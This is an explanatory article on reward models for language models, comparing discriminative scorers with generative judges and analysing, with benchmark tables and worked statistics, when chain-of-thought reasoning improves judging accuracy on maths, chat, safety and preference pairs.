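# When reasoning before judging makes reward models more accurate, and when it does not

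## Two kinds of reward model and how their accuracy is tested

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers mainly use reward models to train a language model to produce answers that score well, or to choose the highest-scoring of N sampled answers to a prompt, a method known as best-of-N. Most reward models are themselves adapted language models, and they fall into two broad families. A discriminative scorer (also called a scalar reward model) reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, and many first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Writing this reasoning takes time and computing power for every comparison, and whether it improves accuracy depends a good deal on the kind of comparison.

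### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the response, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing the result of a maths problem with the known answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers depend on a reference answer or an exact specification, and much of what people ask a chatbot has neither. No one can specify exactly what makes a letter of apology good, for example. For such tasks, developers collect judgments and train a reward model to imitate them.

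Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual procedure. People see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they think better. The picked answer becomes the "chosen" half of a preference pair and the other becomes the "rejected" half. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, then connects these choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

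Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 4.5 has no meaning on its own. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and grows as the order reverses.

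*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter scorer, gave to three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct description, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong description scored 4.66. The gap between the correct description and the long wrong one is 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18. The formula gives σ(−0.18) ≈ 0.455, so the correct description has a 45.5% chance of winning. Against the short wrong description, its chance is about 50%. In training, the pair with the long description would incur a penalty of about 0.79. A scorer that put the correct description two points ahead would give it an 88% chance and incur a penalty of only 0.13.

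### Three designs

Developers typically build a discriminative scorer by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and the answer once and scores the answer without writing any text.

A direct judge keeps the original layer. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) adds the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after a problem and its solution. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers in much the same way, using the two tokens that stand for "the first answer" and "the second answer".

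A reasoning judge samples a chain of thought before giving its verdict, so the verdict depends on that text as well as on the prompt and the answer. Because two sampled chains of thought can lead to different verdicts, Zhang and colleagues draw 32 and average the resulting probabilities of "Yes". Mahan and colleagues take a majority vote over 32 verdicts.

| Design | What happens | Score of answer y to prompt x |
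|---|---|---|
| Discriminative scorer | One reading, no text | r(x, y), from the added layer |
| Direct judge | One reading, then the probability of the verdict token | p("Yes", given x and y) |
| Reasoning judge | Sampled reasoning v, then the probability of the verdict token | p("Yes", given x, y and v), often averaged over many samples of v |

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the difference. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for one streaming service and takes two others that cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution being scored misses the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 and puts his savings at $42. The correct figures are $16 and $34. The discriminative scorer gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning judge recalculated the price of the bundle, and its averaged score was 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, so it illustrates the mechanism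 but not how often this happens.

Whether a reward model is generative and whether it reasons are separate properties. A direct judge is generative but writes no reasoning. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes the opposite combination, a reward model that writes a critique of an answer and then feeds the prompt, answer and critique into a scoring layer, which outputs a number. Many comparisons set a discriminative scorer against a reasoning judge, which changes both properties at once. If the judge is more accurate, the cause may be the reasoning, the generative format or different training data. The inputs often differ too, because a discriminative scorer usually rates one answer at a time while a judge often sees both answers together.

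A cleaner test changes only the reasoning. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which introduces a test set of legal questions in Chinese, switches the thinking mode of hybrid models on and off while keeping the other settings fixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses only generative models, and compares judges that reason with judges that do not. The labels in results tables do not reliably show which models reason. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models into scalar, generative and reasoning ones, but describes the reasoning of the generative group as superficial, which means that some models in that group do write out some reasoning.

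Prompting alone can turn a general language model into a reasoning judge. To get a better judge, Mahan and colleagues had a model reason about pairs with known labels, then trained it on the reasoning that led to the right verdict. A variant also used the failed reasoning as examples to avoid. Chen and colleagues first trained a model on reasoning written by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. The reward was +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Because bad reasoning can still lead to a right verdict, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a second reward for the reasoning.

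### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model prefers the answer labelled better. Guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues count a discriminative scorer as correct on a pair when it gives the answer labelled better the higher score.

Testing judges requires more rules, and those rules affect the measured accuracy. The order of the two answers can sway a judge, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) runs every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% under that rule. Verdicts also vary with sampling. *OSReward* (2026), a study of reward models for agents that operate computers, reports that rerunning the same judge on the same input flipped 6–9% of its verdicts, although overall accuracy stayed stable.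 A limit on output length can cut off a judge, unlike a discriminative scorer, before it reaches a verdict. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), this lowered a judge's score on JudgeBench from 88.3 to 83.7 under a cap of 4,096 tokens.

### What the labels rest on

How meaningful an accuracy figure is depends on the labels used to calculate it. In correctness tasks, such as mathematics or code, the label depends on whether an answer is right. In preference tasks, neither answer is wrong, and the label depends on which one people like better. Harmful requests don't fit either category well, because their labels depend on a policy about what a model should refuse.

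*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a preference that depends only on taste, leaving a judge nothing to work out. The instruction asks for a question that someone can answer with yes or no. One answer asks whether you had lunch today, the other whether you attended the meeting, and the lunch question is labeled as better in an existing dataset. Zeng and colleagues excluded this pair and kept only pairs with an objectively better answer. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the resulting labels, compared with 63% and 66% in two earlier datasets that included pairs decided by taste.

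Most of the definitions needed to follow the research come from five test sets. RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) appeared in 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, which is built from votes and checkable problems. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder format, with one right answer among four in every category except Ties, so guessing scores 25% and results are not directly comparable with those on the original. Both versions of RewardBench were still in use in mid-2026, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

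| Test set and category | What the comparison contains | What the label rests on |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat (358 pairs) | Answers from a strong and a weaker model, or with far-apart GPT-4 ratings | General quality, closest to taste |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard (456) | Mostly an answer that follows the instruction and one that does not | Correctness, apart from 37 pairs that differ mostly in style |
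| RewardBench, Safety (740) | A refusal or harmless reply against a harmful one; for harmless prompts, help against refusal | Policy |
| RewardBench, Reasoning (1,431) | Right and wrong maths solutions; working and buggy code | Correctness |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality (475 prompts) | One accurate answer, three with factual errors | Correctness, as two language models judged it |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following (160) | One answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding a letter | Correctness, by program |
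| RewardBench 2, Math (183) | One right solution, three wrong | Correctness, by majority vote and hand check |
| RewardBench 2, Safety (450) | Answers that do or do not handle a risky request properly | Policy |
| RewardBench 2, Focus (495) | One on-topic answer, three that miss the request | Correctness, in the sense of following the instruction |
| RewardBench 2, Ties (102) | Several right answers and several wrong ones | Correctness, with no strong preference among right answers |
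| RM-Bench, Chat | A factual answer and a version with planted errors | Correctness |
| RM-Bench, Math (529) and Code (228) | A right and a wrong solution | Correctness, by known answers and unit tests |
| RM-Bench, Safety (441) | Refusal against compliance, in both directions | Policy |
| JudgeBench (350) | Right and wrong answers on knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42) | Correctness |
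| PPE, human preference (16,038) | Two chatbot answers and a user's vote | Taste |
| PPE, correctness (2,555 prompts) | Right and wrong answers on knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following | Correctness, by program |

"Chat" is the most misleading label in this table. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 419 come from LLMBar, the test set that Zeng and colleagues built, and in 319 of those the wrong answer was chosen to mislead. One method was to take an instruction, find a similar but different one, and use a stronger writer's answer to the wrong instruction as the rejected answer. For example, one prompt asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The chosen answer is "96", and the rejected answer neatly explains the general formula, 6s², but never gives the number. Another prompt asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen answer is short and names the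 independence referendum, while the rejected answer is a full paragraph on the region's culture and politics that leaves the event out. Zeng and colleagues then dropped any candidate pair that most of eight ChatGPT-based verdicts got right. Chat Hard therefore contains many pairs in which the more polished answer fails the instruction, so a gain there is evidence about how well a model checks answers against instructions, but very little evidence about how well it judges taste. RM-Bench's Chat category also tests correctness, since its rejected answers contain planted factual errors.

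Some benchmarks separate correctness from style better than others. In RewardBench's maths pairs, a human wrote the right solution and a model wrote the wrong one, so a scorer might get some of them right from style alone. RM-Bench mostly avoids this by taking both answers from GPT-4o, although some of the harmful replies in its Safety category come from another model. It also rewrites each answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Its "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. JudgeBench also draws both answers from GPT-4o, but it is small, and a score of 70% on its 42 coding pairs has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. For the factuality labels in RewardBench 2, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. Malik and colleagues only spot-checked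 the results, so a mistake that both models share can end up as a label.

In 490 of the 740 safety pairs in RewardBench, the preferred answer is the cautious one. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds alarming, and the preferred answer is the one that helps. A reward model that always preferred caution would therefore score 66% on Safety. Some of these labels also depend on refusal policy. A company with a different policy would reverse them, and neither choice would be an error.

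The main evidence on taste is the human-preference half of PPE, which holds votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues exclude tied votes when they compute accuracy. These votes reflect more than taste, because 2,564 of the prompts involve maths and voters may have preferred the answer that was right, or the one that only looked right. RewardBench offers much less evidence on taste. Its Chat category and the 37 style pairs in Chat Hard make up 395 of its 2,985 pairs, about 13%, and many of the rejected answers in Chat are simply poor. A high average on RewardBench therefore mostly reflects correctness and refusal policy.

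## Measuring what reasoning adds

The simplest way to measure what reasoning adds is to run the same model as a judge with reasoning on and off, and compare its verdicts pair by pair. Hybrid models such as Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, make this easy because one setting in the code that formats the prompt controls whether they reason at length before answering. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in size, architecture or training data can't explain a change in the verdicts.

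### Setting up the comparison

The judge should get exactly the same prompt with reasoning on and off, because instructions alone can change its verdicts substantially, and that change could easily be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests judges that check AI-written clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. With reasoning off, one judge flagged 9.6% of the notes that had a fact missing and 8.9% of the flawless notes. When the prompt also told it to look for missing information, still with reasoning off, those shares rose to 40.3% and 31.8%.

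The judge should see every pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores exactly 50%, and the tester can count how often swapping the answers changes which one the judge prefers. The two verdicts on a pair are not independent, so treating 1,000 pairs in two orders as 2,000 separate observations misstates the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups, to account for the correlation within each group.

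Running each mode several times also helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise that comes from sampling a model's answers. The sampling noise was typically larger, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance if the tester treats their scores as separate samples. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies when models judge answers instead of solving problems.

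### The disagreement table

Suppose that a tester runs a judge on 1,000 pairs in each mode and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| | Direct verdict right | Direct verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | 755 | 205 | 960 |
| Reasoning wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 96.0% with reasoning and 77.0% without. The 755 pairs that both modes get right and the 25 that both get wrong contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the 220 disagreements:

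gap = (205 − 15) / 1,000 = 19.0 points

The two averages do not determine the cells of the table. With totals of 960 and 770, the number of pairs that only the direct verdict gets right could be anything from 0 to 40. If it were 0, reasoning would never turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, and saving compute would be the only reason to turn it off. If it were 40, the direct verdict would be right on every pair the reasoning judge gets wrong. The number of pairs that only the direct verdict gets right is also the most that picking the better mode for each pair could gain over always reasoning. Here it is 15 pairs, or 1.5 points.

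Two modes with the same average accuracy can still differ on individual pairs. If both score 85%, they might agree on every pair, or each might be right on 100 pairs that the other gets wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a small example of this, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again at high reasoning effort. Its pass-or-fail agreement was 84.0% both times, but five decisions changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. The cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, improved from 72% at the minimal setting to 84% at the highest. These runs compare more reasoning with less, so they don't show how either model would perform with none. But they do show that a result for one model may not hold for another, even on the same kind of task.

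The disagreements also show whether a gap could be luck. If reasoning made no difference, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and 220 tosses would seldom split more unevenly than 125 to 95. A split of 205 to 15 is far outside that range. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results. With b pairs that only reasoning gets right, c that only the direct verdict gets right and N pairs in all, the standard error of the gap is

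√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

which comes to 1.4 points in the example. Working pair by pair matters most when the gap is small. Suppose that reasoning scores 91.0% and the direct verdict 89.5%, with 30 disagreements in favour of reasoning and 15 against. The formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.5 is probably real. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives 1.3 points, and the same gap looks like noise.

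Two runs of the same mode would also disagree on some pairs. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, judges gave the same verdict on the same note across repeated runs 93.2% of the time. At that rate, two runs of one mode on 1,000 pairs would differ on dozens of them. The 15 pairs that only the direct verdict got right could therefore all be sampling noise, while the 205 could not. To check whether reasoning harms some verdicts, a tester can run the direct mode twice and count the disagreements. The tester can also take the majority verdict across repeated runs before testing, as the clinical study does.

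### Qwen3 on RewardBench

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with thinking on and off. They used all four RewardBench categories, showed every pair in both orders and kept the prompt content the same. They followed the recommended sampling settings for each mode, so the settings differed slightly (a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without). The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with thinking, and the gain in percentage points.

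| Qwen3 model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 (+19.1) | 44.5 → 46.6 (+2.1) | 47.8 → 48.1 (+0.3) | 51.5 → 70.3 (+18.8) |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 (+6.6) | 46.6 → 60.1 (+13.5) | 71.6 → 71.7 (+0.1) | 65.8 → 86.9 (+21.1) |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 (+1.0) | 60.1 → 78.8 (+18.7) | 84.2 → 87.7 (+3.5) | 77.1 → 96.1 (+19.0) |

The headline result for the 4B model is an average gain of 10.5 points across four categories, but no single category gained close to 10. Someone who relied on this average to choose a judge would underestimate the benefit for maths and code by almost half and overestimate it tenfold for ordinary chat.

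In the table above, the gap between the two modes is largest for Reasoning, the category with maths and code, at 1.7B and 4B, and narrowly largest for Chat at 0.6B. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap. The gap for Reasoning exceeds the gap for Chat Hard by 7.6 points at 1.7B but by only 0.3 points at 4B, which is far too small to mean anything with 456 pairs in Chat Hard.

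Gains in points also depend on how much room the model had to improve. The 4B model already got 95.1% of Chat right without thinking, so it could gain at most 4.9 points there. Thinking cut its errors by about 83% in Reasoning, 47% in Chat Hard, 22% in Safety and 20% in Chat.

Jayarao and colleagues describe Chat Hard as a category of subtle differences and ambiguous answers, and conclude that reasoning is crucial for ambiguous evaluations. That interpretation is doubtful because only one answer follows the instruction in most Chat Hard pairs, so there is little ambiguity for reasoning to resolve.

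Even with thinking, the smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than guessing. It also failed to give its verdict in the required format on 13.9% of the Reasoning comparisons with thinking and 7.5% without, so its scores partly reflect a failure to follow the output instructions. The 4B model failed in this way less than 1% of the time in either mode, so its scores are the least affected of the three.

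The same paper has a table of disagreements for the 4B model, given as percentages of verdicts. The last column is the third divided by the fourth.

| Category | Both right | Only thinking right | Only non-thinking right | Neither right | Verdicts gained per verdict lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.43 | 2.66 | 1.82 | 2.10 | 1.5 |
| Chat Hard | 56.26 | 22.53 | 3.96 | 17.25 | 5.7 |
| Safety | 81.54 | 6.15 | 2.70 | 9.60 | 2.3 |
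| Reasoning | 79.85 | 16.58 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 9.6 |

In Reasoning, thinking corrected almost ten verdicts for each one it spoiled. In Chat, it corrected 19 and spoiled 13 of the 716 verdicts (358 pairs, each judged in two orders). Chance alone would often produce a difference that large, so the true gain in Chat, measured at one point, could easily be zero. In Safety, thinking corrected about 91 verdicts and spoiled about 40, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, a written rubric raised Safety accuracy more than thinking did for both the 1.7B and the 4B model.

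One row is inconsistent with the main results. Adding 79.85 and 1.72 gives an accuracy of 81.6% without thinking in the Reasoning category, but the main results give 77.1%. The paper does not explain the difference. If 81.6% is right, the gain in Reasoning is 14.9 points, and Chat Hard does have the largest gap at 4B, though still not at 1.7B. The gain in Reasoning is large either way, but its size is uncertain by about four points.

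A smaller multilingual test gives some support to the main results. On a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, a multilingual counterpart of RewardBench, thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy by 20.3 points in Reasoning, 10.9 in Chat Hard and 4.4 in Safety. Accuracy in Chat fell by 0.1 points.

### Whether thinking makes the judge harder to sway

Jayarao and colleagues also tested how easily irrelevant features of the input change the 4B model's verdicts. They swapped the order of the answers or added a sentence to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers or that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. For the verbosity test, they used only pairs with a verifiable label and had another model pad the worse answer with redundant phrases. The figures are average consistency in per cent.

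| What changed | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| A claim that most people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| A claim about who wrote an answer (a named model or a human expert) | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| A claim about an assistant's demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

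Thinking raised every average but did not help in every category. When the prompt named the supposed author of an answer, consistency fell slightly with thinking in Chat (from 97.7 to 96.9) and in Chat Hard (from 85.7 to 83.7). In the order test, both modes scored 95.3 in Chat.

The order test helps explain the accuracy gain. In Reasoning, consistency under swapping rose from 76.4% to 96.4% with thinking. A judge whose verdict flips with the order is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half credit for that pair. Flipped verdicts therefore lowered accuracy by about 11.8 points without thinking and about 1.8 with it. By this rough estimate, around 10 of the 19 points gained in Reasoning came from pairs on which the judge stopped following position. That fits a simple account in which a judge that cannot tell which solution is right relies on other differences between them,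 and working through the problem removes the need to do so. Consistency alone does not make a judge accurate, since it can pick the wrong solution in both orders.

### Three benchmarks and larger judges

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, extended the comparison to Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, using a temperature of 0.6 in both modes. The gains were largest in maths and coding. In safety and knowledge they were small, and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy. JudgeBench's knowledge questions are correctness tasks, so basing labels on correctness is evidently not enough to make reasoning helpful. The judge also needs something it can work out from the prompt, because thinking longer does not supply a fact that the model never learned.

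Across all the study's evaluation data, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra accuracy available from picking the better mode, reasoning or not reasoning, whenever the two disagree shrinks with model size, because larger models already judge well without reasoning. The average gain from reasoning does not shrink as steadily, since the 8B model gained 5.7 points and the 4B model 4.5.

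This trend may not hold for much larger models. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) switches thinking on and off in models that include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 as they sort astronomical alerts into five classes. Thinking raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for the three frontier-scale models with significant gains, and among the models that benefited, stronger ones benefited more. Classifying alerts is different from judging answers, but the result shows that large models can still gain from reasoning when a task is hard enough for them to make mistakes without it.

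Zhang and colleagues sort individual cases into three patterns, each with an example in the appendix.

In the first case, judging correctly requires checking the working. A JudgeBench maths problem depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor because it is 7 × 7, so the total is 8. One of the two solutions missed the extra factor. Without reasoning, the judge chose that solution because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, it did the count itself, found the mistake and chose the other solution.

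In the second case, surface cues are enough. Two answers from RM-Bench explain why Mars looks red, one naming iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The model correctly picked iron oxide both with and without reasoning, so the additional text only added computation.

In the third pattern, reasoning brings in irrelevant criteria. A multiple-choice question from JudgeBench's knowledge category has an option about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a 128 Hz tuning fork. Without reasoning, the judge chose the response labelled better, which gave a different option as its answer. With reasoning, the judge treated the question as mainly about vibration, marked that response down for not fully explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz, and chose the wrong response.

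The tuning-fork example only partly fits the pattern it illustrates. The demand for a comparison with 256 Hz is beside the point, but the judge also seems to have concluded that the wrong option was correct, which is an ordinary factual error. The verdict without reasoning may also have been partly lucky, since it cited the winning response's detail and single answer as strengths. The three patterns are plausible and match the gains by category, but Zhang and colleagues do not count how often each one occurs.

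### How much the judge writes with reasoning off

In both studies, the judge seems to have written some explanation even with thinking off. Zhang and colleagues asked for "a short explanation" in one mode and "an explanation" in the other. By Jayarao and colleagues' estimates, the 4B model without thinking spends 18–30% as much computing on output as on reading the prompt, far more than a verdict of a few tokens would need. Both studies therefore compare long reasoning with a brief rationale, and they don't show how much the brief rationale adds on its own.

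*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests that more directly. Its judges normally explain themselves before deciding, but a follow-up experiment prompted them to output only the decision. Their verdicts became less consistent on both the easy and the hard part of the test set. The experiment measures consistency, not accuracy, but it suggests that even a modest explanation helps. If so, the gains that Jayarao and Zhang report understate the difference between a judge that reasons first and one that outputs only a decision.

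*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared quick verdicts of at most 10 tokens with reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens. On maths, 8 of the 13 judges that ran in both modes were more accurate with the quick verdict, while on general tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, 8 of 13 were more accurate with reasoning. The prompt probably explains the difference. The judges saw one solution at a time together with the reference answer, so judging maths meant comparing two final results, which left little to work out. The quick prompt also included an instruction to look only at the final answer, which suits that task and may account for part of the difference.

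Their results are another example of an average that hides large differences between tasks. Over all eight datasets, Qwen3-4B scored 87.6% with quick verdicts and 87.8% with reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 11.6 points on the general tasks, and from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, the pronoun test, but losses elsewhere cancelled nearly all of this. A tester should therefore give the judge exactly the information it will have in use, because a test that includes reference answers will underestimate the benefit of reasoning for a judge that has to work without them.

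The measured increase in compute from reasoning also depends on the method. Jayarao and colleagues count all compute, including reading the prompt, and find that the 4B model uses 1.5 to 2.5 times as much when it thinks. Zhang and colleagues count tokens and find that the same model uses about 6 times as many. The two figures are compatible because reading a long prompt takes most of the compute when the judge writes little.

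### Comparing published models

Many developers will compare a reasoning judge with a non-reasoning one in a results table instead of running an on/off test. The two judges usually differ in several other ways, and any of these differences can affect the scores more than reasoning does.

The most obvious thing to hold constant is the base model. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking raised accuracy in all four categories for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. But comparing only the 1.7B model with thinking to the 4B model without it would wrongly suggest that reasoning lowers average accuracy from 79.1% to 77.9%, makes no difference on Chat Hard, and lowers Safety by 12.5 points. Comparing different models from the same company can be just as misleading. *AstroAlertBench* leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its paired comparison because they are different models, not one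 model in two modes. Sometimes the provider makes a clean test impossible. When *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* repeated part of its experiment with a Gemini judge, the provider did not allow reasoning to be turned off, so the model family and the amount of reasoning changed together.

Differences in training data are harder to see in a results table. Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 67.3%, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons and scored 79.9%. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but DeepSeek trained its version further on reasoning text from a much stronger model. The gap of 12.6 points is more than twice the 5.7 points that Qwen3-8B gained from switching reasoning on, and the comparison can't show how much of it came from writing out reasoning and how much from the extra training.

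Switching Qwen3's thinking on and off also shows only what reasoning adds to that model. With thinking off, Qwen3 is a general chatbot answering quickly. A direct judge or a scorer trained on preference pairs might do considerably better, which would make the gain from reasoning smaller.

Published scores may rest on different numbers of sampled verdicts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge with no reasoning scored each note from 0 to 10. Asking it eight times and combining the scores made it better at telling a clean copy from a flawed one. Its success rose from 89.5% to 93.9% when the flawed note had added or altered content, and from 58.5% to 63.4% when content was missing. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-4B without thinking, where Jayarao and colleagues found that aggregating three verdicts added between 0.3 and 1.6 points, depending on the category. *Generative Verifiers*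 averages over 32 chains of thought, while a discriminative scorer reads each answer once. Part of such a judge's lead may come from the averaging, so the scorer should be compared with the judge's score from a single chain of thought.

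## Judging mathematical solutions

Mathematics was among the subjects where switching reasoning on raised accuracy most. A solution printed in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) helps explain why. In the problem, Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville. The solution calculates 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, then adds 1,000 to get 1,550 for the population of Sun City. The correct answer is 12,000. The solution is short, orderly and in the expected format, and a weak judge scored it at 0.68, high enough to accept it.

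### Checking by re-solving

A judge that reasons can solve the problem itself. Roseville has 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 5,500 people, so Sun City has 2 × 5,500 + 1,000 = 12,000. The solution's answer is 1,550, so the judge can reject it without finding the error. The judge can also check the solution line by line. The first line is wrong because the result should be 5,500, and the second is wrong because it doesn't double Roseville's population. If the judge's answer differs from the solution's but it finds no error in any line, it has a reason to recheck its own work.

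A discriminative scorer has to score a solution in a single pass over the text. Its layers may do some arithmetic, but it can't write down an intermediate result such as 5,500 and use it in the next calculation. For longer problems, it has to rely on features of the text that accompanied correct answers in its training data, such as a confident presentation or a familiar method.

Those cues can work very well on one test and fail on another. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) lists one version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scorer with 27 billion parameters, at 98.1% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, where a human wrote the right maths solutions and a model wrote the wrong ones. On maths pairs from PPE, where models wrote both, the listed accuracy is 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. RRM-32B, the paper's own reasoning judge, scored 98.3% and 94.3% on the same two tests. Its training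 data included right and wrong solutions to maths problems, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Still, a scorer that reliably checked the mathematics would not drop to chance when the source of the solutions changed.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns the idea of re-solving into a simple model. A judge without a reference answer forms its own answer, which is right with probability c, and its verdict depends on whether the two agree. Suppose that there are k possible answers and that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Then:

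P(accept a right solution) = c

P(accept a wrong solution) = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

If a judge solves a fraction c of problems that each have k possible answers, its accuracy on a test where half the solutions are right is the average of c and 1 − (1 − c)/(k − 1). With four options, a judge that solves 70% of problems would score 80%, and one that solves 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would score 50%. When the answer can be any number, k is very large and accuracy approaches (1 + c)/2, which is 85% for the judge that solves 70%.

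In this model, the judge's answer is independent of the solution it is judging. That is often doubtful in practice, because language models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes. If the judge's wrong answer matched the solver's wrong answer half the time, the 85% would drop to 77.5%. In the Sun City problem, a solver that did the arithmetic correctly but overlooked the word "twice" would get 6,500. A judge that overlooked the same word would also get 6,500 and accept the solution, and its reasoning would look like a successful check.

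### Comparisons with a shared base model

The survey by Liu and colleagues collects several comparisons between a discriminative scorer and a generative reward model built from the same base model. One comes from *Generative Verifiers* by Zhang and colleagues, which used best-of-16 selection on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The discriminative scorer chose a correct solution 91.0% of the time, and the generative model did so 93.4% of the time. These figures measure the accuracy of the selected answers, so they also depend on how often the 16 solutions included a correct one.

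The 2.4-point difference is modest, although it amounts to about a quarter of the remaining errors. It is also slightly uncertain, because Liu and colleagues read the 91.0 off a published chart. Part of the difference may come from averaging over many chains of thought. The gap was wider on MATH-500, a set of competition problems harder than those used in training, where the scorer reached about 39.0% and the generative verifier 44.6%.

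Liu and colleagues also draw on *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. Khalifa and colleagues' model, ThinkPRM, writes out a check of every step before labelling it correct or incorrect. They compared it with DiscPRM, a discriminative process reward model made from the same base model.

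| Comparison | Measure | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K | Best of 16 | 91.0* | 93.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH-500 | Best of 32 | 39.0* | 44.6 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, MATH-500 | Best of 32 | 80* | 87* |
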